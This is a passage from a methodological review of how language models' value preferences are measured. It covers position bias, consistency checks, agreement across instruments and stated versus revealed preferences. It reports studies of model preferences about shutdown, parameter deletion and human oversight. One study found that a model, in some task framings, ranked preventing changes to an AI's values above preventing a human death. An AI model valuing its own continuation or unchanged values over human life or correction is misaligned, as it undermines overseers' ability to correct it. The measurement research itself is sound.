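The answers of instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question but were not generally closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but it was nearer to the census than to a uniform split on only six of the 25 questions.

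Uniform answers can also look like a point of view. An earlier study found that base models best represented people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. These were the groups whose answers were closest to uniform on that survey. A model that splits evenly on every value question could similarly appear moderate.

All of these models are old, and Sauter and Schirmer found that current chat models often lean clearly to one side of a dilemma. The census results are therefore weak evidence of how often current models lack a settled answer. They do show that a model can average near one half when the question has almost no effect on its answer.

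### Order effects that do more than break ties

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found in *Fragile Preferences* that the position a model favoured depended on how good the options were. They had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose the stronger of two job candidates or the better of two colours for a child's room. The options came in four levels of quality, and each pair was drawn from a single level. If models used position only to break ties, we might instead expect each model to favour the same position whenever it is indifferent.

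The models tended to choose the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The quality level at which they switched varied by model and by task. GPT-4o-mini, for example, favoured the first colour in the top two levels but the first résumé only in the top level. Yin and colleagues suggest that models may compare each option with a reference point learned in training. But they say this does not clearly explain their results with three options, where two of the models sometimes favoured the middle one.

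Many dilemmas used as value questions offer two bad outcomes, and position bias may run in the opposite direction there from its direction in choices between pleasant outcomes. An analyst who measures the bias on pleasant outcomes and subtracts it from choices between harms could therefore make the error larger.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether models have preferences between options that appear tied. At temperature 0, each model chose the same position at least 98% of the time at every level of colour quality. The researchers then asked about each pair 50 times in each order at temperature 1. In eight of the 12 combinations of model and quality level, one colour won significantly more often than the other.

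They call a preference robust if the same option wins in both orders at temperature zero, and fragile if it appears only at temperature 1. In their example, one option is worth 5.1 and the other 5, and coming first adds 0.2. Without noise, the first option always wins. If random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 is added to the first option's value, the better option wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. It wins 62.5% of the time on average, so the preference can be detected with noise but not without it.

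We can't estimate from these eight cases how often ties hide preferences in general, because all three models are small and date from 2024, and the researchers deliberately selected pairs without a consistent winner. With 100 answers per pair, a split must reach about 61 to 39 to be statistically significant, so the remaining four pairs may hide smaller preferences. Where token probabilities are available, an analyst can look for a hidden preference by averaging the log-odds from only two calls. In the example at the start of this section, the hidden preference is 0.5, the average of 4.5 and −3.5.

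Strong position habits can also create misleading differences between averages. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, scientific paper or film. Each pair appeared in both orders. In the 27 runs with recorded positions, position decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%.

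Llama 3.1 70B preferred model-written product descriptions in about 83% of trials when another model had written them, but in only 63% when it had written them itself. Position bias can explain this gap. Position decided 72% of the items with Llama's own descriptions and only 26% of the others. When position decides an item, the model-written description wins in one order and loses in the other, which pulls the average towards one half. Among the items where Llama made the same choice in both orders, its own descriptions did better by about two points.

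These figures imply that Llama chose its own text on about 96% of the items that position did not decide. The 72% that position did decide may have been real ties, which would mean that Llama had no preference on most products but almost always favored its own text on the rest. It seems at least as likely that a habit of choosing by position hid a preference on many of those items.

A model's tendency to favor one position may not be stable. In two runs of the same comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first film summary 11% of the time in one and 49% in the other. Such a change would be odd if models had learned to signal indifference by always choosing the same position.

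### Counting only the choices that agree

An analyst can also set aside the dilemmas where the model's answer changes with option order and count only the rest. This approach has a basis in economics. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) asked how to judge what is good for people whose choices depend on irrelevant features, such as how the options are presented. Under their rule, x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. When choices conflict, the rule leaves the two options unranked.

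For the model that answers A in both orders, the rule gives no ranking of candour and care, whereas an average would give 0.5. The rule's "never" is too strict for sampled replies, because one stray reply in 100 would remove the ranking. A practical version ranks one option above the other only if it wins a clear majority in both orders.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, extended the idea to groups in which researchers observe each person only once. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. If the default only pulls people towards itself, the 40% who opt in want to share their data and the 35% who opt out do not. These two groups, the consistent choosers, make up 75% of customers, and 53% of them (40 / 75) prefer to share.

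A model can answer every dilemma in both orders, so an analyst can see directly which choices agree. In this invented survey, a model answers 100 dilemmas between candour and care:

| Choices in the two orders | Dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Candid in both | 40 |
| Caring in both | 10 |
| Same letter in both | 50 |

Averaging counts each same-letter dilemma as one half, which gives candour a share of 0.65. Counting only the dilemmas where the model's choices agree gives 40 / 50, or 0.80.

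If the same-letter dilemmas are real ties, 0.65 is a fair summary. If the model has preferences on them that resemble the ones it shows on the other dilemmas, 0.80 is more accurate. If it has no settled answer on them, 0.80 describes half of the survey and no number describes the rest. Goldin and Reck similarly say of people that if inconsistent choosers have no relevant preferences, the analysis can stop at the result for the consistent ones.

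If the model does have hidden preferences, 0.80 may still be badly wrong, because the dilemmas with consistent answers are not a random sample. The model chooses the same value in both orders when its preference is stronger than its position habit. If its preferences for candour are mostly strong and its preferences for care mostly weak, it might prefer care on 40 of the 50 same-letter dilemmas and candour on only ten. Overall, it would then prefer each value on 50 dilemmas, so its true share for candour would be 0.50.

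Goldin and Reck give a formula for this selection error:

overall share = share among consistent choices − cov / consistency rate

Here cov is the covariance between preferring candour and choosing consistently. In the example it is 0.15, and the consistency rate is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.80 − 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.50. The covariance depends on hidden preferences, so nobody can calculate it from the answers alone. Goldin and Reck found a strong relationship of this kind when they applied their methods to a workplace pension plan. Employees whom the default influenced more were also more likely to prefer joining the plan.

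Without further assumptions, the survey shows only that the share for candour is between 0.40 and 0.90, depending on how the 50 hidden preferences are split. If consistency is unrelated to the direction of the preference within each topic, an analyst can narrow this range by estimating the share separately for each topic.

Another method changes how easily option order sways the choice without changing the preference itself. With people, researchers might ask some participants to memorize a ten-digit number while they choose. With a language model, they could switch reasoning on or off, but this may also change what the model prefers, in which case the method would fail.

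Choices that stay the same when the options are reordered can also contain errors, because a habit such as choosing the longer option doesn't depend on their order. Goldin and Reck note that their method corrects only for features that the researcher varies. Żatuchin recommends recording the position of every choice and modelling its effect instead of dropping the affected items.

### Offering "no preference"

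The prompts in Mazeika and colleagues allowed only A or B, so the models had no direct way to express indifference. If giving the same letter in both orders means that a model is indifferent, then a model that can also answer "the two are equally good" should choose that answer mainly on the pairs where it repeated the letter. If the model has a preference that its repeated letters don't show, it may still pick one of the two options.

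Experiments with people offer some support for such a design. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) had 308 people choose repeatedly from 15 sets of money lotteries. Participants could put off a choice at a small expected cost, which they did rarely and mainly when the choice was hard. About a quarter behaved throughout as if they had one stable ranking, and around half of that group were indifferent between at least two different lotteries. Earlier experiments also found that people choose more consistently when they don't have to choose.

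Dohmen and Gerasimou respond to Davidson and Marschak's warning by counting reversals as indifference only if the resulting ties are consistent with the person's other choices. An analyst can apply the same condition to a model. Suppose the model's choice between a and b depends on their position, as does its choice between b and c, but it reliably prefers c to a. At least one of the two apparent ties is then not real indifference, because otherwise the model would also be indifferent between a and c.

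A third answer has its own label and position, so these need to be balanced across prompts too. A chat model may also choose it out of a trained habit of staying neutral, even on dilemmas where its forced choices are firm. Separate answers for "equally good" and "I cannot say which is better" would help distinguish indifference from the lack of a settled answer, although a model's description of its own state could be wrong.

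### Improving one option

A more direct test is to make one option slightly better and ask again in both orders. In the painting question, the friend might mention that she usually welcomes honest opinions, which strengthens the case for telling her. If the model was indifferent and answered A only to break the tie, it should now choose telling her in both orders. If the change slightly favors keeping quiet instead, the model should choose that in both orders.

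If the answers do not change, a strong habit may be outweighing the improvement. The analyst can improve each option in turn by larger amounts and record the smallest improvement that makes it win in both orders. With a preference of 0.5 for telling her and a habit of 4, "tell her" needs an improvement of more than 3.5 and "keep quiet" needs more than 4.5. Half the difference between these two amounts is 0.5, the hidden preference. For an indifferent model, both options need the same improvement, however strong the habit. A model without a settled answer may switch back and forth as the improvement grows.

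This calculation requires measuring improvements in a common unit, such as money. When GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money, position determines its choice at $3,000 but not at $1,000 or $10,000. Suppose further questions showed that it answers A in both orders for every sum from $1,500 to $8,000. If its habit of answering A is equally strong at both ends of that range, and its preferences depend on the ratio between sums, the true point of indifference is about $3,500. At $2,000, GPT-4o would prefer the car but still answer A in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues report only three sums, which are too few to tell whether $3,000 is a point of indifference or just falls within such a range.

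Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a much larger test of this kind. They took 100 outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between each version and the same 30 other outcomes, ten times in each order at temperature zero. If a model has coherent preferences, an outcome's win rate against a given alternative should never fall as the outcome gets better.

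On average over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these sequences never fell. The models nearly always chose the better of two versions of the same outcome, so they could tell which was more desirable:

| Model | Better version chosen directly | Sequences that never fell |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% |
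| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% |

Ajayi and colleagues report that win rates were mostly near zero or one, not one half, so indifference cannot explain most of the failures. The models made firm but mutually inconsistent choices, which suggests that some of their preferences are not settled. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, but it lowered the share for GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%.

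The test is strict because a single dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. On average, the closest steadily rising or falling curve explained 93% of the variation, so most sequences had a clear trend despite the dips. Some neighbouring versions may also have been too similar for the models to distinguish.

The test can also miss a model's habit of choosing by position. A model that always answers A wins half of its trials with every version. Because this rate never falls, the model passes. For dilemmas with averages near one half, an analyst should therefore also check that the win rate rises.

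## Checking whether the corrected value holds across question formats and in behaviour

Suppose an analyst has balanced the option orders, pooled 20 wordings and found that a model favours telling the friend the truth about her paintings with a probability of 0.80. If this number describes one of the model's values, it should help predict what the model does when the question takes another form. On a scale from 1 to 10, the model should rate telling her above keeping quiet. When a user shares photos of weak paintings and mentions that she has just resigned from her job, the model should be franker than one that scored 0.30.

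An analyst can test this in four steps:

1. Correct the answers within one instrument, such as a forced choice.
2. Put the same dilemmas to the model through another instrument, in another context or as a task in which it has to act, and correct those results too.
3. Compare the two sets of results dilemma by dilemma.
4. Work out how closely they would agree if the value were fixed and only noise differed.

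The last step matters because noise limits how well any two instruments can agree. Suppose two instruments measure exactly the same thing, but only 60% of the variance in each one's scores is repeatable. Their scores will correlate at about √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.6. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore be close to the maximum for these instruments, but poor for two instruments with almost no noise.

### Why agreement among paraphrases is not enough

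Pooling answers to close paraphrases of a question cannot remove the effect of its format, because the paraphrases share that format. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) put nine scenarios to several older models in two formats. In one, the models gave the highest yearly tax they would accept, and in the other they voted yes or no on a stated amount. A Claude Haiku model named typical maximums of $575 to $1,650. But it voted yes to $3,000 every time, even though the vote assumed a lower income, so repeating the vote alone would not have revealed the inconsistency.

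Rewording can also affect some measures more than others. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) had five models rewrite its prompts. Decisions that required models to act on a value were highly stable across the versions, while models' reports of their own values were moderately affected. Neither result shows whether the decisions match the reports.

A value can hold up in some respects and not in others, so it helps to separate what a change of instrument or context might disturb:

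- **Rank of models:** whether one model still scores above another.
- **Order of outcomes:** whether a model still prefers the same outcomes or values to others.
- **Absolute level:** whether the score itself, such as 0.80 or $1,000, stays the same.

If every level stays the same, so do the rank and the order, but the rank and the order can stay the same when levels change. A company that wants the more candid of two models needs only the rank to hold. The claim that a model puts human lives above money requires the order to hold. A claim about how much money it would trade for a life requires the level to hold, which it did not for the tax answers.

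### Fifteen outcomes and five instruments

Several research groups have measured what models prefer and reached conflicting results, but they used different models, outcomes and instruments, so nobody could tell what caused the disagreement. In August 2026, Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, held the outcomes and models fixed and changed only the instrument. The 15 outcomes came from debates about the welfare of AI systems. They included shutdown, deletion of the model's parameters, repetitive work, and keeping or losing human oversight. Eight models faced every outcome through five instruments, five times each:

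- **Forced choice:** the model picks one of two described states of the world.
- **Numerical ramp:** the model can collect points, but an option carries a cost that rises in numbered steps. The score is the step at which it gives up the points.
- **Verbal ramp:** the same, with the cost described in words.
- **Exchange rate:** the model states how much of one outcome it would trade for another.
- **Self-prediction:** the model predicts which of two options it is about to choose.

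The instruments have different units, so Hung standardised the scores, giving each model the same average and spread on each instrument. This keeps the order of the outcomes and the relative gaps between them but removes absolute levels, so the study cannot test whether those levels hold across instruments.

Only five models had a score in every cell: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Hung divided the variation in their scores by source:

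| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, the same for all models and instruments | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Outcome, varying with the instrument but not the model | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| A model's own preferences, stable across instruments | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| A model's own preferences, changing with the instrument | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Differences between repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

The main result concerns only the two rows about a model's own preferences, which show how its profile differs from other models' profiles. The share that changed with the instrument is 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279), or 87.6%.

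Noise would produce some apparent change even if each model had fixed preferences. Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model answered all five instruments from a single preference profile. The share averaged 27.8% in these simulations, with a 95th percentile of 36.5% and a maximum of 44.2%, far below the measured 87.6%.

Instruments agreed when their questions were nearly the same. Averaged over all eight models, outcome scores correlated at 0.99 between forced choice and self-prediction, and at 0.86 between the two ramps. But forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. If Hung had used only forced choice and self-prediction, their agreement would have looked like strong evidence of a stable value.

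### Instruments against repeats

The same variances show how reliably a study of a given size would measure what is particular to each model. With n instruments and k repeats, the reliability is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 / n + 0.3279 / (n × k))

It has the same structure as the budget formula for wordings and repeats, with instruments in place of wordings:

| Instruments | Repeats | Reliability |
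|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.516 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.810 |

Doubling the repeats in Hung's design raises reliability by 0.03, while doubling the instruments raises it by 0.17. With a single instrument, even unlimited repeats would only bring reliability to 0.124. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about an individual case, would take about 38 instruments with five repeats each, assuming that new instruments differ as much as the existing ones do. A researcher who wrote 38 variants of the forced choice would get high agreement without learning whether that agreement extends to a ramp.

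Hung's coefficient leaves out preferences that all the models share. To measure only how one model orders the 15 outcomes, we also count the shared outcome variance as signal and the shared instrument effect as error. The formula then gives 0.65 for Hung's design and 0.27 for one instrument with five repeats. A model's ordering of outcomes is therefore easier to measure than how it differs from other models, but a single instrument still measures that ordering poorly.

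### Human oversight and the limits of the design

Hung also analysed each outcome separately, which shows whether the models keep their rank on that outcome when the instrument changes. Reliability was 0.894 for human oversight, the only outcome above 0.80. It was 0.769 for acceptance of criticism, 0.746 for the properties of a successor model, and only 0.305 for shutdown.

The estimate was zero for four outcomes, including parameter deletion and the ability to leave a distressing conversation. This doesn't mean the models were indifferent. Within individual instruments, they differed more on parameter deletion than on any other outcome, but these differences did not carry over to other instruments.

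These separate figures are based on only five models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculated a similar coefficient for five models' safety scores and got 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The result for human oversight is a good reason to study that outcome further, but it may not hold for other models.

Hung dropped Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes, a retrained version of that Llama model. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions and gave an exchange rate of zero whenever it answered an exchange-rate question. Hermes's replies often hit the length limit. The results therefore leave out the models that were hardest to measure. Hung kept Gemini, although 96% of its exchange rates were also zero, so its exchange-rate profile came from very few nonzero answers.

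The verbal ramp may also contain a scoring error. Hung had to write its wording for favourable outcomes, and both negative correlations between instruments involve this ramp. Its scores seem unlikely to be completely reversed, since correcting that would turn the correlation of 0.86 between the two ramps into −0.86, but some outcomes could still be scored wrongly. Neither problem can explain the main result, because the share that changed with the instrument stayed between 78% and 93% when Hung removed any one instrument or any one model.

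Each instrument had only one wording, so the 87.6% includes the effects of both the format and the particular wording. Pooling several wordings within each instrument might lower that figure, but the study does not show by how much, or whether forced choice and the ramps would then agree.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

*STONIC* made a similar comparison using ordinary dilemmas instead of outcomes for the model itself. It presented 5,144 situations from four collections to 35 configurations, each an open-weight model with fixed settings. The models rated each possible response separately, chose between responses in both orders, and wrote their own answers without seeing any options.

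In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its comparisons. The model's free answer focused on legal options, safety and regaining control. Averaging the values behind these three results would hide that each task produced a different answer.

The study therefore set a rule for when researchers may pool results from different formats. The results must first be reliable within each format, and at least 80% of the data must be usable in each of the four collections. The values found for a situation in one format must also resemble those for the same situation in another format more than those for a randomly chosen situation. This difference must be statistically significant, go in the same direction in at least three collections, and hold when any one collection is left out.

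No configuration met the rule, because none had enough usable data on values in all four collections. Ratings and choices involve options that people or models wrote in advance, so a program has to infer which values each text supports. The main program found no value in 47% of the free answers. In the 18 configurations where ratings and free answers could be compared, the resemblance was always positive but small. The failure to meet the rule therefore does not show that the formats measure unrelated things.

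Comparing ratings directly with choices avoids that program. In the 17 configurations with usable data, the typical model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half. Ten of the 17 passed all the checks. These results suggest that models rank the responses to a dilemma somewhat consistently.

The rankings of ten broad values, such as security and benevolence, had a typical correlation of 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. A standard questionnaire about values had a correlation of 0.04 with the free answers, but it covered different situations. Some of the drop for free answers may come from the scoring, because even human annotators agreed only moderately on which values a text expressed.

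When models later had to choose between their own free answer and the prepared responses, they strongly preferred their own, with a typical score of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is consistent with a stable view of the situation, but also with a preference for their own style.

### Stable rankings and moving scores

The results from GYROval, a benchmark by Didenko and colleagues, are more favourable. In it, 20 models chose between two defensible actions in 224 scenarios. One axis measured the share of choices that favoured secular over religious values, and the other measured the share that favoured personal freedom over obedience. The scenarios covered seven themes and put the model in four roles: giving advice, acting as an agent, choosing on someone's behalf, and judging someone else's actions.

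Scores differed substantially between roles and between themes. Averaged over all models and both axes, the share was 0.573 when models acted as agents and 0.797 when they judged others, a difference of 0.224. The largest difference between themes was 0.207. The scenarios also varied by role and theme, so their content may explain some of these differences.

The ranking of the models was more stable. The average rank correlation between roles was 0.65 for freedom against obedience and 0.35 for secular against religious values, where random rankings would average zero. Because each role had its own scenarios, even perfectly stable models would have reached correlations of only about 0.80 and 0.56. The correlations were 0.90 and 0.79 between English and Russian versions of the same scenarios, and 0.97 and 0.99 between two sampling temperatures.

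The ranking was stable across roles only at its extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, while T-lite, a Russian model, ranked 19th on the freedom axis in one role and 4th in another. GYROval therefore supports ranking models that differ clearly, but not drawing conclusions from small differences in rank or from the absolute level of any score.

A simple equation shows why the ranking can survive when the scores move so much:

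score of model m in condition c = a(m) + b(c) + d(m, c)

Here a(m) depends only on the model, b(c) shifts every model equally, and d(m, c) is a shift specific to model m in condition c. Suppose three models score 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75 as advisers. If they all score 0.20 higher when judging others, their ranking stays the same even though every score has changed. If only the lowest model scores 0.20 higher, it overtakes the middle one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) likewise doesn't count shifts common to all models as error in rankings of AI agents.

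Hung's standardisation removed each model's overall level before the analysis, so that study could not have found a stable overall ranking of models like GYROval's. It measured how each model's order of outcomes changed. GYROval also used a forced choice throughout and combined about 112 scenarios on each axis into one score, which averages out many differences between scenarios. A model's rank on such a score can stay fairly steady while its preferences about particular outcomes change with the instrument.

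GYROval's fixed option order may also have made its ranking of models look steadier. The option that raised the score usually came second, so a model that tended to pick the second option would gain a similar amount in every role, theme and language. This would keep its rank stable without reflecting any value.

### The task around the question

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) kept the forced choice but changed the task. They asked five models to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script that required choosing between two options. In a neutral version, they asked only the question. The models could reason before choosing and saw each pair in both orders.

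One experiment compared countries on qualities such as having better "vibes" or a more interesting culture. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly changed the choices in 37% of tests, while rewording the prompt did so in 10% and changing the temperature in 5%. At the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce significant changes in about 5% of tests. Testing only paraphrases would have missed most of the instability.

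The other experiment used 50 outcomes, many from Mazeika and colleagues, including deaths prevented, money gained and changes to the model itself. The overall order was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks. For example, saving a life nearly always ranked above a sum of money. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the changes were largest for outcomes involving animals and human lives.

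Some of these changes matter for safety. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other tasks. An auditor who used only the neutral prompt would have missed this.

Absolute trade-offs also varied across the five tasks. The study took the ratio of two outcomes' fitted utilities as the exchange rate between them. For the typical pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Part of that gap is probably noise, since the highest of five noisy estimates will exceed the lowest even if the true rate is the same in every task. Comparing the tasks two at a time gave a typical ratio of 1.55. The study supports a broad ranking of outcomes, but undermines the finer ranking and any fixed exchange rate for a life.

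When a model's answer shifts in a Reddit post, what it would choose for itself may have changed, or it may only be predicting what a Reddit user would say. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate these two explanations. Either way, the neutral answer is a poor predictor of what the model will write in that setting.

In a smaller experiment, they also ranked nine models by the emotions and personality traits in their free writing. The average rank correlation between tasks works out at about 0.58, almost identical to GYROval's figure for roles when both axes are combined. Trhlik and colleagues compare their result with perfect stability and conclude that no ranking is independent of context, while Didenko and colleagues compare theirs with chance and conclude that the ranking survives. The models differed much less in the writing experiment, typically by 0.3 percentage points, against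 a range of 28.8 points in GYROval, so small shifts could easily reorder them.

### Stated and revealed preferences

A model may endorse honesty over loyalty in general but choose loyalty in a particular case. Researchers call the general answer a stated preference and the choice in a described situation a revealed preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much the measured gap between the two preferences depends on which answers the prompt allows.

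In one study, researchers asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, two at a time, and ranked the values by how often each one won. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which each action supported certain values, and ranked the values again based on the models' choices. A high correlation between the two rankings would mean that the order of values carries over from general statements to particular cases.

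When the general questions and the dilemmas both forced a choice, the correlation varied widely between models. The researchers then allowed "equal" and "it depends" as answers to the general questions, and left those answers out of the ranking. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models' correlations fell to around zero or below.

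Leaving out neutral answers removes comparisons where the model has only a weak preference or none, which can make the stated ranking more accurate. It also selects the easiest cases, as does counting only choices that stay the same when the option order changes. In the dilemmas, some models gave neutral answers almost every time, so too few choices remained to produce a useful ranking. The low correlations there are therefore weak evidence that the models' values conflict.

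The results support a stable order for some strong preferences but cast doubt on any single figure for the gap. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions and told it to follow that order in the dilemmas. For many models, the choices then matched the ranking less well. A stated ranking may therefore be a poor description of how a model decides, even when the model is given the ranking.

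These "revealed" preferences still come from hypothetical questions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared single decisions of the kind used in psychology and economics with moves in strategic games. Every model appeared to care a lot about the environment in the single decisions but substantially less in the games. Models also gave more weight to a partner's payoff in the single decisions. They showed almost no concern about inequality in either setting.

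### Preferences as incentives

A model might work harder to bring about an outcome it values. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models. They first had each model choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving 1,000 people from one country or from another, and fitted utilities to the choices. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

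The models then wrote essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcome.

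Excluding ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons (95% interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 model-task combinations showed a reliable benefit. Larger differences in utility did not help, and neither did reasoning, which the researchers tried on the essays.

The models could write better texts when asked to. Adding a direct request to make an effort raised the win rate to 76.8%, with a clear benefit in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised it to 61.2%. When the prompt said that success would fund something harmful, the texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts whose prompts named no outcome. The models therefore responded to the promised consequences in some cases, and the judges could detect the difference.

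This result doesn't change the ranking of outcomes within the forced choice, since the fitted utilities predicted new choices very well. It undermines the inference that the model will work for the outcomes it chooses. But a null result for effort doesn't show that a preference is an illusion, since a conscientious translator may care more about one charity than another and still do equally good work for both.

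Other kinds of behaviour may follow preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and pattern of refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. In *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models persisted at a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the donation. Whether a corrected value predicts a model's behaviour may therefore depend on whether the model is making a choice, giving advice or putting effort into a task.

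For the question about the paintings, advice is the most relevant behaviour. A researcher could write conversations in which users show work they hope to make a living from, then check whether models with higher corrected scores give franker replies. Independent raters would need to judge the replies. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a similar design to compare models' descriptions of themselves with 2,500 of their replies. In that study, 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies. Their ratings served as the main standard because language models used as judges may share the biases of the models they judge.
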